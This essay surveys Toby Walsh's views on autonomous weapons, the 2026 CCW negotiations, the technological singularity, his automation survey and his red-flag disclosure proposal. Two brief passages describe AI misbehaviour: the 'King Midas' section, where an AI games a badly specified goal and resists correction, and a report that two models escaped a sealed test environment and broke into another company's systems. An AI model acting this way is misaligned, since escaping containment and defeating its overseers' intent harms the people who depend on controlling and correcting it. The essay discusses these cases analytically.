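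These precedents help Walsh's case less than he suggests. A blinding laser is a distinct device, and its victims are evidence that someone has used it. Autonomy may be only a software setting on a drone that can also fly under remote control, and the wreckage doesn't show which setting was on. Ryan Gariepy, the first person to sign the founders' letter, was chief technology officer of Clearpath Robotics, the first company to call for a ban. Yet he told IEEE Spectrum that he had not identified any feature that makes a weapon fully autonomous and is easy for outsiders to check. He suggested auditable safeguards that would let investigators trace an attack to the person who authorised it.

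### Could machines fight more lawfully than soldiers?

Ackerman also thought that armed robots might cause fewer casualties than armed humans. Rules of engagement depend on things such as whether someone has a weapon, is pointing it at you or has fired it, and he argued that sensors can detect these. He applied the same standard to robots in combat as to self-driving cars, which don't have to be perfect to be worth using, only safer than human drivers. If armed robots could save lives, he asked, wouldn't people have a duty to develop them? Arkin had made a similar case in a guest post for IEEE Spectrum, based on humanity's "dismal record" on the battlefield. He was not against a ban in principle but considered one premature.

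Walsh replied in the 2015 article that nobody knew how to build an ethical robot, and that hackers could change the behaviour of any computer. Robots could not yet tell civilians from combatants or judge whether an attack was proportionate. He also cited leaked documents suggesting that nearly nine in ten people killed by drone strikes were not the intended targets, even though a human made the final decision. He concluded that computers would do much worse. That doesn't follow, since a poor human record could equally be a reason to look for an alternative.

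Russell, Tegmark and Walsh made a better argument in their joint reply to Ackerman in IEEE Spectrum. They said that if trained soldiers break the laws of war so often that robots would do better, it makes little sense to trust dictators and terrorists to use robots lawfully. Ackerman had compared a well-programmed robot with a badly behaved soldier, but the robot's owner chooses how it is programmed.

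Walsh's 2023 evidence suggests a way to get some of the benefit without giving up control. A human would choose the target and fire the weapon, which could then act on its own only to break off the attack if the target turned out not to be legitimate. This would prevent some mistakes without letting a machine choose a victim. It would be less useful for a drone that searches an area for hours, since whoever launches it doesn't yet know what it will find.

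### What counts as autonomous?

The most detailed academic criticism of the 2015 letter comes from Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018), in *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"*. They point out that its definition of autonomous weapons shortens one in a 2012 US Department of Defense directive. The original covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention "once activated", including those a human can override. The letter also uses "AI weapon" and "autonomous weapon" interchangeably, although an autopilot can work without AI. Ganascia and colleagues would prefer to ask which of a weapon's functions are automatic, since automatic target selection raises the difficult questions and automatic navigation has caused little controversy.

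They also see a tension in the arms-race argument, because weapons that take the resources of a major power to develop are unlikely to become cheap enough for warlords any time soon. But the critics acknowledge that others could copy some of the technology once it exists, and that civilian companies were already ahead of military ones. Both points make cheap weapons more likely. Ganascia and colleagues thought technical problems might delay the feared weapons "perhaps indefinitely", but later developments have made that forecast look doubtful.

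Another critic, the military robotics researcher Jai Galliott, called the letter "misguided and perhaps even reckless" in *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them* (2015). He objected that navies already used such weapons, such as the Phalanx, an automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles. Walsh replied in *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*, published in The Conversation, that the Phalanx was defensive and that the letter opposed only offensive weapons. However, he has used a Samsung sentry robot on the border between North and South Korea as an example of a weapon that should be banned. A gun that guards a border could easily count as defensive too, so the distinction is less clear than his reply suggests.

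By 2023, Walsh considered the debate over definitions a distraction. He argued in evidence to Parliament that the UN treaties on the spread and prohibition of nuclear weapons work without defining them, and that international consensus would likewise produce an informal definition of autonomous weapons. He expected it to allow existing fire-and-forget missiles but not weapons that act on their own for minutes, hours or days. One weakness of the comparison is that governments can usually agree on whether something is a nuclear bomb, whereas Gariepy knew of no easy way to check whether a weapon was fully autonomous.

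### What happened in Geneva

Walsh said in the 2017 press release that the first letter had helped to push the issue up the UN's agenda and begin formal talks. Governments agreed to those talks 17 months after the letter, which is consistent with his claim. But they had been holding informal meetings on the subject in Geneva since 2014, and Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, had raised it in 2013. The letters attracted signatures and press coverage, but there is no proof that governments would have decided differently without them.

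The 2015 signatories wanted to prevent an arms race. Less than three years later, Walsh told the Future of Life Institute (2018), "That arms race has begun." In his 2023 evidence, he accused Russia of exploiting the CCW's consensus rule to stall progress, and suggested starting with weapons that might be easier to agree on, such as autonomous weapons aimed at people and autonomous nuclear weapons.

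The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted negotiations on a treaty to begin by the end of 2026, but the prospects were poor. In February, China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused to sign a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. In November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked the CCW's review conference to launch negotiations. Australia was not among the seven sponsors.

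*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, so the account is not neutral. A clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. But the CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision, and Russia and the United States pressed for weaker language. By Friday afternoon, the plan was for a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. It later became an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding parts.

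At about two on Saturday morning, the text still referred to negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both that phrase and the word "negotiate", and both were gone by half past three. On 21 November, the conference agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, without deciding whether it would be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". The new deadline is 2028, and any state can still block binding rules.

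Drones that can strike targets on their own have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread, according to activists cited by ABC News. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) reports that in July the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, a system that detects drones and automatically aims firearms at them. Because Bullfrog is a defence against machines, it probably falls outside the ban that the 2015 signatories wanted.

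In the UNSW interview of July 2025, Walsh said that algorithms were increasingly controlling the drones in Ukraine. By then he was one of 12 members of an international commission that advises governments, the UN and NATO on the responsible use of AI in the military. He called AI "the future of warfare" and talked about building agreement on its responsible use, but did not repeat the call for a ban.

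## Books and stated views on AI risk (2016–2026)

In 2017 Walsh said that in the short term he worried more about stupid AI than smart AI. His views on smart AI appear in two papers on AMPLify's publication list. One is about whether machines could improve themselves until they far exceed human intelligence, and the other reports when experts expected machines to match people at most jobs.

Walsh's *The Singularity May Never Be Near* dates from a workshop in February 2016, four months before the AMPLify grant began. The version on the grant's list came out in 2017.

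### Could machines improve themselves without limit?

Walsh defines the technological singularity as the point at which a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially, soon exceeding ours by orders of magnitude. The mathematician I. J. Good set out the basic idea in 1965. He argued that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities, including designing machines, could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Walsh doubted that the singularity would happen, but he expected machines to surpass people and thought in 2016 that this would take 30 or 40 years.

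He starts with two quibbles. In mathematics, a function such as 1/(1−*t*) has a singularity because it goes to infinity as *t* approaches 1. Exponential growth, such as 2<sup>*t*</sup>, stays finite at every finite *t*. Whether growth is exponential also depends on how you measure intelligence. A machine that scores 10, 100 and 1,000 in successive years gains only one point a year on a logarithmic scale.

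Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, had published similar arguments a year before Walsh but thought a singularity was more likely than not. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), he replies to each of Walsh's six arguments and thanks Walsh for encouraging the paper.

Walsh first argues that faster computers won't necessarily be more intelligent, since a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy answers that nobody has tried training a dog for thousands of years, and that an old processor too slow for live speech recognition could manage it if sped up. But speeding up the processor only helps if it has a program that already works slowly, and a dog probably doesn't have one for chess. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites a better reply, that besides being faster, a machine might represent problems in more powerful ways than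 people do.

Walsh's next argument, which he calls "anthropocentric", is that predictions of a singularity often treat human intelligence as a tipping point, though it is only one part of a spectrum that starts somewhere around the cockroach. He considers it circular to object that humans are special because only they can build new intelligence, since this assumes that we are clever enough to build a machine that can start the process leading to a singularity. Yampolskiy defends the human threshold with the Church–Turing thesis, which he takes to say that a person with unlimited time and paper can compute whatever a universal computer can. This doesn't help much, because a cheap laptop with enough memory is also a universal computer, and being one doesn't enable it to design its successor.

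The "meta-intelligence" argument is stronger, and both men rate it highly. Walsh argues that being good at a task is different from being good at getting better at it. A program might learn to understand texts or prove mathematical identities without being able to improve its own learning algorithm. Deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition by 2016, but no speech recogniser had improved deep learning; people had done that, with difficulty. Yampolskiy replies that a machine better than people at everything would by definition be better at AI research. He admits that raising intelligence much further could still prove impossible, and calls this "probably the strongest" of the objections.

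### Shrinking gains and hard limits

The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that a machine that could design a slightly better machine could start a chain leading to superintelligence. The argument assumes that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next generation. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence doubles in about eight generations and grows a hundredfold in 49.

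Walsh thinks the gains are more likely to shrink, because AI researchers tend to make the easiest improvements first. If a machine starts at 100 and each gain is half the one before (50, then 25, then 12.5), it can improve forever without reaching 200. The problems may also get harder faster than the machine gets cleverer, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen called the "complexity brake".

Yampolskiy points out that shrinking gains can still add up to infinity, as in the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …. But this sum grows extremely slowly, passing 2 at the fourth term and 10 only at the 12,367th. A machine that improved like this would eventually outgrow any limit, but it would hardly be an explosion unless each generation also took much less time than the last. His more useful reply is that a cleverer machine might find more valuable improvements, in which case the gains need not shrink at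 all.

Walsh also expects intelligence itself to have limits. Some are physical, such as the speed of light. Others might emerge from complexity, much as human social groups seem limited to between 100 and 250 stable relationships. He concedes he has no reason to think humans are close to such a limit, but sees no reason to think it is far above us either. Yampolskiy replies that the limits may be so distant that we would never notice them. Walsh's case is weaker here than on diminishing returns, since a limit a thousand times above human intelligence would still allow the events people fear.

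The last argument comes from computational complexity. Some problems are undecidable, meaning no program can solve every case, and others take so long that even exponentially faster computers would not help. Yampolskiy answers that a superintelligence doesn't have to solve impossible problems, because there are plenty of solvable ones. Walsh notes that complexity results are often about the worst case, while AI researchers look for methods that usually work. The same caveat applied to his proof with Aleksandrov that it is hard to compute how to gain by lying at the food bank.

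Together, the six arguments make a good case that a runaway is not inevitable. Most of them describe only something that might prevent one, so they don't show that a runaway is improbable, which is what Walsh set out to argue.

### The survey behind *2062*

The other paper, *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017), is about jobs. In 2013, the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US employment was at risk of automation within two decades. They had trained a program on 70 occupations that a small group had labelled by hand, 37 of them as at risk. In January and February 2017, Walsh asked much larger groups to label the same 70 occupations. He also asked them when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a computer doing most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

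The AI experts were authors from two leading conferences. The robotics experts were conference authors and fellows of a professional society. The non-experts were readers of The Conversation who followed a link in an article about a poker program.

| Group | Replies | Jobs at risk, out of 70 (mean) | 10% chance (median) | 50% chance (median) | 90% chance (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 200 | 31.1 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
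| Robotics experts | 101 | 29.0 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Readers | 548 | 36.5 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

(Only 473 of the readers are in the figures on jobs.)

The experts expected fewer jobs to be at risk than the public did, and expected human-level machines to arrive decades later. Across the survey, people who gave later dates tended to think fewer jobs were at risk. Walsh concluded that society might have more time to prepare than the public feared, and that researchers should dampen expectations.

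The dates are less exact than they look. Respondents had to choose from 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never", and Walsh estimated medians such as 2061 by interpolating between the options. The medians of 2109 and 2118 are even less certain because they lie beyond the last dated option. The readers had just read about a computer beating top poker players, which may have made them expect faster progress.

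The title of Walsh's 2018 book *2062* also comes from the survey. It is the year by which the experts supposedly expected machines to match humans. The paper doesn't give that year, but it is the average of the two expert medians, weighted by group size. The title is odd for such an uncertain forecast, since the AI experts gave a 10% chance by 2035 and a 90% chance only after 2100.

*More than programming?* (2023) also considers whether automation causes lasting unemployment. It recalls that a 1964 memo warned of mass unemployment that never came. But it adds that past experience could be a poor guide for us, as it was for horses, which might have felt safe in 1900 after a century of technological change.

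### A red flag for machines

A machine doesn't have to be very intelligent to fool people. In *Turing's Red Flag*, Walsh (2015) proposed a law that would require designers to make autonomous systems unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and require the systems to identify themselves at the start of any interaction. The name refers to Alan Turing, whose test has a computer pass itself off as human, and to an 1865 British law that required someone to walk in front of motor vehicles with a red flag.

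Walsh admitted that the old law had been excessive and had suited the railways, which competed with motor vehicles. But he liked its principle that people deserve a warning while a technology is new. He accepted that society might repeal his law too once AI became normal.

Walsh's main example was self-driving cars, which could carry special plates or a flashing magenta light. Other drivers could then assume, for instance, that the car would stop at a red light. He also thought poker players would want to know if an opponent was a program. When he asked Apple's Siri whether it was a computer, it would not confirm or deny this. Computer-written news was a harder case, and Walsh was unsure where to draw the line between a table of share prices and a match report.

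The proposal has some awkward cases. Walsh mentioned interactive fiction and, more controversially, robot companions for the elderly, which might work better if they seemed human. *The Human-or-Machine Matter* (2023) adds programs that train therapists by imitating patients, where constant reminders that the patient is a machine could spoil the exercise. Consent in advance would solve many of these cases. Others took up the idea, including *Montreal AI Ethics Institute's Response to Scotland's AI Strategy* (2020), which raised concerns about machines manipulating people who think they are talking to a person. Walsh returned to it in *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022), where he imagined special lanes for self-driving cars.

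Later laws require part of what Walsh wanted, though nothing shows that lawmakers got the idea from him. A 2018 California law forbids using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further by requiring providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The Act set August 2026 as the start of this duty. The duty protects only humans, while Walsh also wanted machines to identify themselves to other machines, so that a program sent to buy a car would know whether the dealer was a person.

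### From *It's Alive!* to *God AI*

Walsh's first popular book, *It's Alive!* (2017), has "killer robots" in its subtitle. It combines a history of AI with predictions for 2050, including that people will no longer be allowed to drive.

*2062* (2018) imagines a society in which machines have caught up with people. Its chapters on war and equality relate to Walsh's weapons campaign and his work on fair allocation. The equality chapter is mostly about the distribution of wealth and power, a much larger problem than dividing a food bank's deliveries.

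*Machines Behaving Badly* (2022) discusses the ethics of AI, including autonomous weapons and fairness. It treats fairness mainly as a question of whether programs treat groups of people equally, for example when they predict who will reoffend. This has little to do with the envy between individuals that AMPLify studied.

*Faking It* (2023) argues that AI imitates human intelligence and has involved deception since Turing's test. Concern about such deception is also behind Walsh's red flag proposal. *The Shortest History of AI* (2025) explains the field through six main ideas and is more of an introduction than a warning.

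*God AI* (2026) is about the risk that machines might end human life or make us obsolete. A notice for a library talk in Sydney, The Weekly Times' *Author's platform* (2026), says the book explores existential risks and what people can do to prevent harm "before it is too late". The notice also describes the book as asking what happens "when" AI reaches the singularity and can improve itself. Walsh had written that the singularity may never be near, so "when" would be a considerable reversal, but the notice is advertising and he may not have chosen the word.

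Walsh's extract *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, published on 5 December 2026, applies the story of King Midas to an advanced AI that receives a badly thought-out instruction and will do anything to carry it out. Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and even his food did. Similarly, a program told to shorten a hospital's waiting list could do so by making the list harder to join. This can happen without malice if the machine's goal leaves out something people care about and the machine has enough power to pursue that goal.

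The Midas problem doesn't depend on a singularity. A machine that had never improved itself could follow a bad instruction disastrously, so Walsh could fear this problem and still stand by all six of his 2016 arguments. Runaway self-improvement would make the danger worse, because people would have less time to notice the mistake and the machine would be better at stopping them from correcting it.

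Researchers who design allocation rules face a harmless version of the Midas problem. For example, the kidney rule MIN does well on the measure it was designed around, but a transplant system may need to aim for more than that. There is no sign that Walsh got the Midas comparison from this work. It was already common among AI safety researchers, and Stuart Russell, who launched the 2015 letter with him, had helped to popularise it.

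### Parliament and the press in 2026

In October 2026 Walsh argued with Australian politicians over how to question AI companies. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had appeared before parliament's committee on AI on 6 October. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Kwon said the company had introduced new measures to prevent further breaches.

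The next day, Walsh wrote in The Guardian that it was "disappointing that the committee didn't lob a few harder questions" at Kwon. When Walsh appeared before the committee on 21 October, its deputy chair, Senator Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why he hadn't supplied those questions (Brookes, 2026, *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*). Duniam had a point, since advice is more useful before a hearing, but committee members can also be expected to prepare for their own witnesses.

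His interviews that year were much friendlier to the technology. In August he told a German reporter that he used AI to go through scientific literature and to help with proofs, according to the Walsroder Zeitung's *KI-Experte Toby Walsh*. He said a scientist who didn't use it would be like an astronomer who didn't use the biggest telescope. But he wrote his own speeches, because "writing is thinking".

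A month earlier he had praised Chinese AI to the state news agency Xinhua. *专访｜中国人工智能发展助力全球共享科技成果* (Nie and Qi, 2026) quotes him as saying that China's open models bring the latest technology to the world at lower cost. He also hoped that Australia and China would discuss AI safety, standards and governance together. As a Chinese state agency, Xinhua had an incentive to select his favourable remarks. An Austrian radio programme about his views from the same week, ORF's *KI* (2026), has a title that translates as "AI: the greatest heist in human history".

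Walsh showed the Xinhua reporters a Chinese-made robot dog. His team was developing a control system that would let it search a disaster site and identify people by itself when communications were poor. An autonomous weapon that hunts people would need many of the same abilities, so the rescue robot may differ little from the machines he wants to ban. The work is consistent with his campaign, which has always opposed a use of the technology.

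### The singularity arguments ten years on

On 25 July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Riemer and Peter (2026) disagreed in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*. By Walsh's definition, Altman would have to show that machines were redesigning themselves and that their intelligence was growing exponentially as a result.

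Riemer and Peter recall that, days before Altman spoke, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed environment during a cyber security test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Breaking into other people's computers is a worrying ability, but it isn't the same as self-improvement.

Walsh's own use of AI is a stronger objection to the meta-intelligence argument. In 2016 he gave proving mathematical identities as an example of something a program might learn without getting any better at learning. Ten years later AI was helping him with proofs, and in the Walsroder Zeitung interview he said that scientists who used it would work much faster and reach deeper insights. AI researchers are scientists, so by his account AI should be speeding up the improvement of AI. A narrower version of the argument survives, because helping a researcher with a proof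 is very different from inventing a better learning algorithm alone.

Walsh's anthropocentric argument that there is nothing special about the human level holds up rather well, but it is not reassuring. AI can speed up research while still failing at many things people can do, so a tipping point, if there is one, could come before machines match us at everything. Yampolskiy had allowed for this possibility.

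None of this settles whether AI research has diminishing returns. Research could go faster and still bring smaller gains if the remaining problems are harder. Testing Walsh's argument would require knowing whether the same amount of AI research, done by successively better AI, produces larger or smaller improvements.

The arguments from physical limits and computational complexity are unaffected, because they are about where progress must eventually stop. The fast-thinking dog argument also still holds, but it shows only that speed is not enough, and recent models have improved in much more than speed.

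Walsh's predictions about the timing of AI progress have held up less well than his arguments. His 2017 survey paper listed natural language understanding among the fundamental challenges for AI, and by 2026 he was relying on AI to digest scientific papers. The readers of The Conversation, whose expectations he had wanted to lower, may turn out to have been more accurate about timing than the experts.

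Walsh's attention has shifted. In 2016 he suggested that without a singularity the effects of AI might be less dramatic than either optimists or pessimists predicted, and that the urgent issues were work and war. In 2026 he published a book on whether AI could wipe out humanity. It is less clear that he changed his mind about the singularity itself. He had expected superhuman machines all along, and anyone who expects them has reason to worry about what they will be told to do, even if they arrive slowly.
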